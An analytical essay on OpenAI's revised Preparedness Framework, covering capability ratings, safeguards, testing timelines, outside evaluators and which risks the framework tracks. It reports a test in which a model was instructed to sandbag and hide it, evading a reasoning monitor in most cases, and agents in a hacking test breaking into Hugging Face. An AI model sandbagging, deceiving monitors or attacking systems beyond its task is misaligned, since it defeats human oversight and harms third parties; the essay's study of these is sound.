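The cybersecurity evidence is much stronger. Altman announced the first High rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. It went to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had built for programming. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that OpenAI then extended the same approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability.

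Astra went a level further, to Critical. Version 2 defines that level in cybersecurity much as the beta did, except that a model now has to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems rather than in all software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control.

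OpenAI judged whether its own forecast had come true, which would normally be a reason for caution, but lenient grading can't easily explain working attacks on real software. Less than 17 months earlier, OpenAI's best model had failed to get through a simulated shop network even when given a rough plan of the attack.

The forecast has not come true for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High in September 2026. The February 2025 warning was about biology, but a model first reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was right that severe risks were close, but its public evidence did not indicate where they would grow fastest. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare safeguards early, since a company that waits for clear signs in one area may have only months to respond.

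This argument is a weaker reason to put less weight on measurement. The safeguard rules depend on OpenAI knowing when a model crosses a threshold, and that has become harder. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a system that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this on its own initiative, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

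### Whether Version 2 secures the safeguards

If the two premises are true, OpenAI needed reliable safeguards. Version 2 describes them more fully than the beta did. For each way a model could cause severe harm, staff must choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether each one works and set a level it must reach. The Safeguards Report must include an estimate of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release or ask for more tests or better protection.

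The commitments are looser than this procedure suggests. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards in an appendix, including training models to refuse, checking users' identities and keeping a model away from the internet, but it calls the list illustrative, not definitive. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security against theft and similar threats. Leadership still makes the final decision, subject to the board, and can act without the Safety Advisory Group.

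Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) drew the harshest conclusion from these features in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies how an object makes actions easier or harder. A fence discourages people from crossing a field, while a high wall may prevent it. Researchers have mostly applied the theory to physical objects and software, but Coggins and colleagues applied it to the framework.

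The researchers first compared the framework's Tracked and Research Categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts risks from the academic literature into 24 groups. They then classified each passage that gives a role to OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. The important distinction is that people can work around a request but not a demand.

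They reported three findings:

- Version 2 requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands none. By their count, it gives low priority to testing in 21 of the 24 groups.
- It encourages OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities, because it removes that level and asks for no extra safeguards below High.
- It allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

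From these findings, Coggins and colleagues concluded that Version 2 does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

The conclusion is true in a sense, but hardly any company policy could meet the standard behind it. Coggins and colleagues argue that Version 2 demands nothing, partly on the grounds that it is materially only a PDF file. The same is true of the beta and of every rival's policy. The beta also let leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group and allowed the release of Medium models. Coggins and colleagues did not analyse the beta, so their study can't show that the rewrite weakened OpenAI's commitments.

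The count of 21 groups is not very informative either, because the catalogue includes environmental damage, unequal job quality and biased treatment, which a policy on severe harm was never meant to cover. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for some of the other risks outside the framework. Their claim that Altman co-led the board's safety committee was outdated. They cited the May 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, but he had left it that September.

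Their point about who decides is harder to answer. If OpenAI's releases will depend on safeguards, it matters a great deal whether one executive can decide the safeguards are good enough. The board's power to reverse a decision helps only if the board learns of the decision in time and is willing to act.

The rule for Critical models is the closest thing to a demand in Version 2, though Coggins and colleagues do not discuss it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and the rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

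OpenAI applied this rule to Astra in August 2026, before it had finished revising the framework. On 7 August, the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient.

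Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the rule. If the new security requirements were the missing standard, then work that met them could continue. If OpenAI had to write the standard into the framework first, it should have stopped developing Astra altogether. Version 2 does not settle this, because it does not specify who must approve the standard or whether OpenAI must publish it. OpenAI made a substantial sacrifice, but it did less than the words "halt further development" suggest.

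The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which exposed a more serious gap. The agents that broke in were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the test was running without them. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, Version 2 requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour only before large-scale internal use, which may not include a test run. OpenAI had foreseen in April 2025 that agentic models would need stronger safeguards, but it wrote most of the requirements to apply at release, and the break-in happened before then.

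## The argument that faster releases need faster testing

OpenAI's forecast about dangerous models was a reason to build better safeguards. The company's separate argument for changing its tests has five steps:

1. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models with less training than before.
2. OpenAI can therefore release better models more often.
3. It has to test each of these releases for dangerous capabilities.
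4. Studies led by experts are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release.
5. Automated tests should therefore do the routine work, with occasional expert studies to confirm that the tests are reliable.

OpenAI did not spell out steps 3 and 4, but the conclusion needs them.

### Better models with less training

For years, the main way to get a better language model was to pre-train a larger one. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Pre-training uses thousands of chips for months, so a company cannot do it often.

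Developers produce reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning after pre-training, using problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming. They can repeat this step with harder problems or better training methods to get a stronger model without repeating the pre-training. They can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which often improves the answers and needs no further training.

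OpenAI worded the claim cautiously, writing in the blog post that it could improve models more frequently and "sometimes without major new training runs".

OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement in Version 2 indicates the pace of progress the company had in mind. It uses the step from o1 to o3 as an example of one generation, and gives four weeks per generation as an example of progress five times faster than in 2024. That puts a generation in 2024 at about 20 weeks. By comparison, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI (2025) built by scaling up pre-training, came out almost two years after GPT-4.

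The premise was reasonable in April 2025, but it may no longer hold. By August 2026 reinforcement learning was a major undertaking in its own right, and the large training run that OpenAI paused that month was a reinforcement learning run.

### Counting the releases

The blog post lists six releases for which OpenAI had published Preparedness findings. The table gives their release dates and adds the April 2025 releases.

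| Date | Release | Days since the previous one | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | – | General model |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | 206 | Reasoning model |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | 49 | Agent that uses a web browser |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | 8 | Reasoning model |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | 2 | Agent running on an early o3 |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 25 | General model |
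| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 46 | General model for developers |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 2 | Reasoning models |

The next release on OpenAI's list came 206 days after GPT-4o. Six more followed over the next 132 days, an average of one every 22 days.

That comparison slightly overstates the speedup, because the list leaves out o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Including it cuts the long gap to 122 days and raises the later average to 31 days. The pace still rose sharply, so OpenAI was right that it was releasing models more often.

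Whether reasoning caused the faster pace is less clear. Of the six releases after o1, only o3-mini, deep research and the joint launch of o3 and o4-mini clearly depended on reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 did not, and Operator is a mixed case because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into an agent. About half of the faster pace came from OpenAI running two lines of models at once and building products on them, which was at least as much a business decision as a technical advance.

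OpenAI has since kept up its pace of releases, increasingly through small updates. In the autumn of 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, four of which were updates or addenda to earlier safety reports. Two of those four covered October changes to the same model, GPT-6 Luna. Nobody could run a laboratory study for each change of this size, so step 4 of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2025.

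### Frequent releases and short waits

Frequent releases make testing more expensive, but they don't require OpenAI to test each model for a shorter time. If it released a model every 22 days and tested each one for six months, about eight models would be in testing at any moment. OpenAI would need many more testers, and each model would come out six months later than it otherwise could, but the company would still release one every 22 days.

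Automation addresses the cost of frequent testing. A company that wants to shorten the wait between finishing a model and releasing it has a different motive, which is to sell the model sooner. There are good reasons to want that, since users would otherwise always have models half a year behind what OpenAI could offer, and rivals might not wait. But the argument in section 1.1 of Version 2 is only about how often models are released. If OpenAI also shortened the wait, the stated reason does not explain that decision.

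Version 2 also limits the work by testing fewer releases. It covers a new or updated release only if there is a plausible chance that the model will reach a threshold for which OpenAI has no Safeguards Report. OpenAI gives every frontier model as an example of a covered release, but includes incremental updates only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. This rule is sensible as long as someone notices the unexpected rise, which is hard without running some tests.

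### How automated tests and deep dives fit together

Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance to signal that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff run all of these tests on every covered model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. To approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model, they should test a version that almost never refuses, using its most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

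A deep dive can include attacks by human experts, consultations, tests by outside organisations or laboratory studies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a combination of tests that need few resources and more rigorous ones that are run less often. This is a common and sensible way to screen for a rare problem, as when hospitals give biopsies only to some patients.

Using automated tests to decide which models get an expert deep dive works only if the tests rarely miss a model that is over a threshold. If they catch nine out of ten such models, and OpenAI orders deep dives only on the models they flag, even perfect experts will never see the tenth. To find out how often the tests miss a model, OpenAI has to run deep dives on some of the models that pass.

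OpenAI seemed to promise this in section 1.1, which mentions "periodic deeper dives that validate those scalable evaluations". But the detailed rules don't say how often deep dives should happen, and they leave the Safety Advisory Group to order one if it needs more evidence. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. OpenAI could easily have closed this gap, for example by committing to one deep dive a year in each Tracked Category, whatever the scores.

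Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. In its report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its standard test for forbidden content was close to saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. That test measures refusals and is unrelated to the Preparedness thresholds, but OpenAI had similar doubts about two of Astra's biology tests. Automation saves effort on each release, but experts still have to write harder questions between releases. This work is slow, and there is more of it when models improve faster.

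### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times spoke to eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers, for its story of 11 April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary from the same day, they said they had just days to assess recent models and that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce risks.

The comparison was with GPT-4, which had six months of testing before its release in 2023. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) adds that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months, which shows what a short test can miss. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should now be "more cautious, not less". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes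 again* quotes a person testing o3 who remembered more thorough testing in the past.

Two of the complaints were about method. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes both.

OpenAI often gave testers a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that it was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, since the public would get a different model from the one they had tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

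OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or giving them extra training, for a particular misuse, such as work on biological weapons, to see how dangerous they could become. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The o3-mini system card, for instance, reports one such result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

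The critics had the better case on fine-tuning, because OpenAI had promised such tests in the beta, which was still in force. Four days after the Financial Times story, Version 2 replaced that promise with a looser rule that the testing method should fit the access attackers are likely to have. Its only example of when to fine-tune is a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) OpenAI plans to release, after which anyone could retrain it. OpenAI can defend the new rule on the grounds that most attackers will only ever type requests into ChatGPT. But the rule also saves time without any automation, by removing one of the most laborious parts of testing from most releases.

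Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and the company pointed to the efficiency of its automated tests. OpenAI made the same argument at greater length in Version 2, which it published a few days later.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the new framework, treated the Financial Times story as contradicting OpenAI's claim that automated tests could keep up with its releases. But the story and the claim could both be true, because automated tests can finish in an afternoon while experts get a week instead of two months to look for what the tests missed. The figures of six months and a few days also may not measure the same thing. The first may be the whole period of testing for GPT-4, and the second may be the time that a particular group had with a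 particular version.

### The time that outside testers had with o3

According to the OpenAI system card, work on o3 and o4-mini by METR, an outside group, "spanned 15 days". That falls between the two figures and is about a twelfth of the time reported for GPT-4. METR must have begun by about the start of April, before Altman announced on 4 April that the models would be released after all.

The card is unclear about which versions METR tested. OpenAI wrote in the card's general remarks that outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and it gave a similar account in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies' safety practices. But the passage about METR mentions only earlier checkpoints. METR may have received the final models too late to repeat its work on them. Either way, the published results are for versions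 the public never used, as the former employee had complained.

Apollo Research and Pattern Labs also had access, as did two government bodies. The US AI Safety Institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, and its British counterpart tested both, plus chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for how long these groups had access.

METR has described its access to other OpenAI models, so it is possible to see whether 15 days was unusual.

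| Model | Release | METR's time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Received an earlier checkpoint one week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days on earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Received access four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks |

The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR, and the GPT-5 figure comes from METR's report on that model. The last figure is from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of such dates. miclchen also records that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These windows are short, but they did not shrink steadily after Version 2, and OpenAI was not the only company with short windows. METR did most of its reported work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

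OpenAI had allowed more time for at least some testing of GPT-4o. Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to snapshots from different stages of the model's training for several months before release. This complicates the complaint about checkpoints, because a company that wants to give testers months with a model must either let them start on unfinished versions or hold back the finished one. The best arrangement is probably a long period with checkpoints followed by a shorter check of the final version. For o3, METR had only 15 days and reported on checkpoints.

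OpenAI can point out that its staff had months before o3's April release to learn what models of this family could do. It first showed o3 on 20 December 2024, 117 days before the release, in a broadcast that Willison covered live. Deep research, which was built on an early version of o3, went through Preparedness tests in February. But these dates also weaken any suggestion that testers had only days because no version of o3 was available sooner.

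How much a tester learns also depends on the kind of access it has. In 2024, METR could not set a confident upper limit on the first o1 models' abilities in the time it had, because small improvements to the scaffolding raised their scores and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. More time would have helped with that, but less with METR's worry about whether o3 was hiding its abilities. METR thought resolving that would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. It had that kind of evidence for GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions that made METR more confident in its results.

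METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on companies for access. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, which METR attributes to the sensitive information it had received. A tester in that position might hesitate to complain publicly about its deadline, which is one reason to take the anonymous accounts in the Financial Times seriously, although nobody can check them.

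### Whether the pace is OpenAI's own choice

OpenAI decides when to release its models, yet it listed faster releases among the ways its "environment" was changing, as if they were outside its control. Reasoning research may have made it possible for the company to launch something every three weeks, but did not require it to. If testing cannot keep up, OpenAI could also release less often, and Version 2 does not explain why it ruled that out.

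The history of o3 supports this objection. Altman cancelled its separate release and later reinstated it, and the state of the technology forced neither decision. The slowdown of August 2026 also supports the objection, because OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays" to its research. The Hugging Face break-in made those circumstances exceptional, but if OpenAI can pause training for two weeks after an accident, it can also delay a launch that long to finish a test.

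A better answer is that automated tests would be worth having even if OpenAI released one model a year, so it hardly matters who chose the pace. Staff can run them every week, on every version, from early in training until after release. A six-month review at the end starts only after the company has built the model, when its incentive to ship is strongest. Frequent tests would also show how quickly a capability is growing, which OpenAI needs to know to prepare safeguards in advance. A weaker answer is that rivals would not wait. That is an argument about competition, and OpenAI did not use it to defend its release schedule.

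This is a good defence of automated tests, but it fits the beta better than Version 2. The beta promised tests throughout training, with a new round triggered by either growth in effective compute or a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The advances in reasoning that OpenAI cited in 2025 were arguably such a breakthrough, so the old rules already covered them.

The introduction to Version 2 still refers to tests during development, but the detailed rules require the automated tests only before release, unless OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before then. In that case, the rules also require tests at a checkpoint during training. OpenAI thus adopted tests well suited to constant use while dropping its firmest commitment to run them constantly. It may well run them more often than Version 2 requires.

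Outside testers had also asked for earlier access. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that developers would ideally do this sort of evaluation before or during training. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside reviews would cover training and internal testing as well as release. Lama Ahmad, who runs its external safety reviews, acknowledged that the company had usually brought in outsiders only before a launch, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI新举措*.

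### Telling efficiency from lost thoroughness

Shorter testing is compatible with both sides' accounts. Losing a month of testing doesn't matter if computers now do in an hour what took a team that month, but it matters a great deal if experts used the time to find things no one had thought to test for. Evidence other than the number of days could show which is true.

| Evidence | If automation only saved effort | If testing became less thorough |
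|---|---|---|
| Deep dives on models that passed the automated tests | Experts nearly always confirm the result | Experts find dangerous capabilities that the tests missed |
| The same tests on a checkpoint and on the released model | Scores barely differ | Scores differ, especially after late changes in training |
| Scores during an expert's time with a model | They level off before the deadline | They are still rising at the deadline |
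| Dangerous capabilities found after release | They stay rare as releases speed up | They become more common per release |

METR's experience with the first o1 models fits the right-hand column on the third point, though it came before Version 2 and concerned one outside group. For o3, comparing checkpoints would be easiest, since METR could rerun its tasks on the released model. Deep dives on models that had passed would be the most informative evidence, because they test the central assumption of OpenAI's argument. OpenAI would have to order those studies and publish the failures along with the successes.

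Outside researchers working at the company might be able to see such records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on site, examining the company's safeguards, monitoring and the alignment of its models. Altman had earlier promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the pilot fell far short of that.

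## The argument for concentrating on the most severe risks

Expert studies take time and money, so OpenAI also had to choose which dangers justified them. The argument behind the "sharper focus" in its blog post is roughly that a company has limited expertise and attention, and a process that can delay a launch is expensive, so that process should cover only risks where a mistake would be enormous and irreversible. On this argument, product rules and monitoring can deal with the other risks.

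OpenAI spent only a few sentences on this argument. Meta (2025) had made a fuller case in its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, from which OpenAI took some of its criteria. Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes, which it identified as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". Unless OpenAI had seen a draft of Meta's framework, it settled those criteria in the ten weeks between Meta's publication and its own.

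Version 2 sharpened the focus only by narrowing the range of dangers with thresholds that can stop a release. It names eight areas, three Tracked and five Research, while the beta had four categories.

### The five criteria

A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria.

| Criterion | What Version 2 requires | Meta's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, plus a scenario that testers can simulate |
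| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm | None |
| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Catastrophic", with no figures |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools from about 2021 | Nearly the same, with no date |
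| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Nearly the same wording |

Biological weapons are an example of a risk that meets all the criteria. A model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, which gives a causal path to harm. Evaluators can use question sets to measure how good that guidance is. An epidemic could kill thousands. Novices had no such help from a model in 2021, and nobody can undo the spread of an infection.

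The 2021 date matters because, without a fixed baseline, every model on the market would count as an existing tool, and each new model would add only a little to what people could already do.

Because the last criterion uses the word "or", a harm that builds up over years still meets it if nobody can repair the harm. To exclude a risk on this ground, OpenAI has to show that the harm is both slow and reversible.

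### Persuasion as a test case

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI reserved the Critical level of persuasion for a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest. It described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

A model that could persuade almost anyone of anything would clearly pose a net new risk, since no propagandist in 2021 could do that. OpenAI had noted that even less extreme forms of strong persuasion usually take a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and that a model could provide them at almost no cost.

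The risk from a highly persuasive model would also be plausible in the sense OpenAI uses, which requires a path from the capability to the harm but not proof that the capability will arrive. A model that could talk officials into giving up secrets, or commanders into ignoring orders, could help to start a war. Such a model may never exist, since people tend to resist being talked into things that hurt them.

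It is more doubtful that the risk from persuasion can be measured. OpenAI had been testing persuasion and publishing the ratings, so it could measure something. But comparing a model's arguments with a person's falls far short of showing whether the model can make people act against their own interests, and no company could ethically test that on the public. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, approved of the removal partly because he thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release. He also thought it was vaguer and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn illustrated the point about harm with a finding by researchers at Cornell and MIT that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, which is persuasion that most people would welcome.

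Poor measurability cannot explain OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, however. Version 2 includes Research Categories for dangers that nobody can measure properly yet. OpenAI put sandbagging and autonomous replication there and promised to work on better tests. If the only problem with persuasion had been its tests, it would have belonged there too.

That leaves severity and the last criterion, and the text of Version 2 points towards severity. OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms", which it defines in a footnote, and that persuasion did not fit. A rigged election could do great damage without killing thousands of people or causing a measurable financial loss.

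But the threshold for severity had hardly changed since the beta, in which OpenAI had counted persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI may have treated persuasion differently in Version 2 because the purpose of the categories had changed. It described the beta's categories as "tripwires", the smallest set of warning signs that would have to appear before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A model's persuasiveness could be one of those signs even if it wasn't catastrophic in itself. In Version 2, the Tracked Categories have to contain the severe harm themselves, which makes persuasion a weaker candidate.

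OpenAI kept some of the old persuasion category. In the beta, that category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Version 2 puts deception by a model under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy, both of which are Research Categories. OpenAI removed persuasion of the public altogether.

### Whether persuasion is reversible

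The last criterion makes sense because if a harm grows slowly and can be undone, a company can release a model, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. Tests before release matter most for harms that can't be corrected afterward.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that reasoning and thought this criterion was the only technical ground in Version 2 for excluding persuasion. But he objected that persuasion can remove people's wish to reverse its effects. Someone a model has persuaded will not ask for help, and an extremely persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive. He thought the problem would begin well below the Critical level.

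Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of treating persuasion as a "mundane and reversible" problem because that is what it was in 2025. Whether he is right depends on the level of persuasion. An influence operation that uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake posts is reversible in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI can close the accounts and other people can expose the campaign. But Mowshowitz has the better argument about a model at the beta framework's Critical level.

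OpenAI did not treat biology that way, since it tracked that risk before any of its models had reached High. It could answer that it had evidence that biological danger was getting close and no such evidence for superhuman persuasion. That is a fair reason to put biology first, but a weaker one to stop looking at persuasion, since a company would learn from regular tests that the situation had changed.

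OpenAI also applied a looser standard to AI self-improvement. It called that risk "potentially irremediable", which is less than the criterion requires. It was probably right to include self-improvement, but persuasion at the Critical level is potentially irremediable too.

Others have applied the same test more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes OpenAI and Meta, published a report that June on how companies choose which risks to cover. One of its reasons for giving some risks special treatment was that their effects could be instantaneous or "potentially irreversible".

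Meta's use of its own criteria is the most awkward comparison for OpenAI. The Meta framework that OpenAI drew on listed large-scale fraud and scams as a catastrophic outcome under cybersecurity. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps both that outcome and the four criteria. Meta's scenario includes automated choice of victims, invented personalities and "grooming", or slowly winning a victim's trust, which is a form of persuasion. OpenAI's beta framework had listed scams among the uses of a model rated Medium for persuasion. The two companies applied nearly the same criteria and produced different lists, which suggests that the criteria leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

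Meta also conceded, as OpenAI did not, that some catastrophic harms may fail the test because they unfold gradually or people can partly repair them. It wrote that these harms "remain serious" and that it deals with them elsewhere. Read this way, the last criterion sorts risks by how a company should manage them, not by how bad they are.

### Waiting for a risk to become measurable

Mowshowitz also objected to the criteria as a whole. Version 2 applies its strict rules only to dangers that OpenAI can already name, trace to a particular harm and measure. He thought a preparedness policy should do nearly the opposite and track risks long before they become problems. He objected most strongly about persuasion, but he also wanted autonomous replication to stay at the top level. He cited RepliBench, a benchmark published that week, as evidence that models were getting close to replicating autonomously.

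For risks without good tests, he proposed instead that OpenAI define High and Critical levels anyway, judge models qualitatively, and treat a model as High if it suspects the model might be.

This is practical, because OpenAI has since done much the same within its Tracked Categories, for example when it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology as a precaution. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it generally treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. If weak measurements are enough to trigger safeguards for biology, they do not seem a strong reason to leave another risk without thresholds.

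OpenAI's position has some merit. If nobody can test a threshold, disputes about it can't be settled, and staff who must assess ten vague dangers before each launch may assess them all badly. But Mowshowitz's proposal would have added few categories, and OpenAI already had tests for persuasion.

Events in 2026 support this more for autonomy than for persuasion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined hacking, a tracked capability, with the ability to act for a long time without direction. OpenAI had left that ability as a Research Category because the threat models for it were not mature enough. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion.

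### Where OpenAI sent the persuasion risks

OpenAI did not claim that persuasion was harmless. It wrote that many of the problems needed answers "at a systemic or societal level", and it listed what it was doing outside the framework:

- The Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views.
- Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying.
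- Its investigators look for misuse, including influence operations, and act against the accounts involved.
- Its researchers study how models affect users' emotional well-being.
- It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets technical standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and it supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

These measures work better against some kinds of persuasion than others. Provenance records can help a viewer recognise a fake video, but they do little about a persuasive conversation with ChatGPT, because the user already knows it is an AI. Investigators can find a foreign propaganda network, but a model that gradually changes its users' opinions without anyone intending it breaks no usage policy. OpenAI has kept the societal approach, and its June 2026 public policy agenda listed deepfakes and content provenance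 as a priority (OpenAI, 2026).

None of the measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back. The beta framework did, and in practice this was the main thing OpenAI gave up. Mowshowitz agreed that society should deal with much of the problem at the Medium level. But he thought that OpenAI should not leave the problem to others even at the High level, and that society could not cope with a model at the Critical level, however well it prepared.

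The experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn on 16 April disagreed, and some were answering different questions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, described the change without criticizing it. He thought OpenAI might now be leaving persuasion to society and regulators, or to its own usage rules, and said the effect of persuasive AI on politics was "still a contested issue".

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, called the framework an example of the technology industry's "hubris". Radsch argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI, and people under authoritarian governments. This is an objection to the severity test itself, because a risk can ruin individual lives and still fall below a threshold of thousands of victims. OpenAI would answer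 that it covers such harms in other ways, and it has since done some of that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 2026 safety report, includes two sets of mental-health tests, one of which uses simulated users.

Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools for detecting manipulated content, thought OpenAI was making a mistake by downgrading deception as a risk when language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was glad that companies published their policies but worried about changing standards. Bogen wrote that it would be troubling if companies gave particular risks less priority just as their models were "inching up" on them.

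Persuasion fits Bogen's description, because OpenAI's models had reached Medium, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. Biology fits it better, because OpenAI had warned in February that its models were on the cusp of High in that category. Yet OpenAI kept biology, which a company trying to remove obstacles to its next launch would have dropped first. Commercial motives may still have played a part in the decision on persuasion, but keeping biology counts against the idea that OpenAI simply dropped whichever risks were becoming inconvenient.

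Mowshowitz added a point that helps to explain the decision without any such motive. He had valued the persuasion category because other companies' frameworks had nothing like it. Adopting criteria similar to Meta's brought OpenAI's list of categories closer to those of other companies.

### Nuclear and radiological risk

Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity test, and their effects are immediate and irreversible. OpenAI still moved them to the Research Categories, citing the secrecy of the expertise involved and the physical barriers to building a weapon. A builder would need fissile material, specialised equipment and a means of delivery, none of which a chatbot can provide.

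Secrecy makes the risk hard to measure, and the physical barriers make a severe outcome less plausible. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with building weapons and tests how well they refuse. If a model turned out to provide meaningful help, OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

This decision drew much less criticism. Mowshowitz was content with it because he considered biology by far the biggest of the four threats in the old category. He was surprised, though, that OpenAI and the government had not yet found a way to run classified tests. The United States also has other defences against nuclear terrorism, such as export controls and guarded stockpiles, which would work regardless of what information a model could provide.

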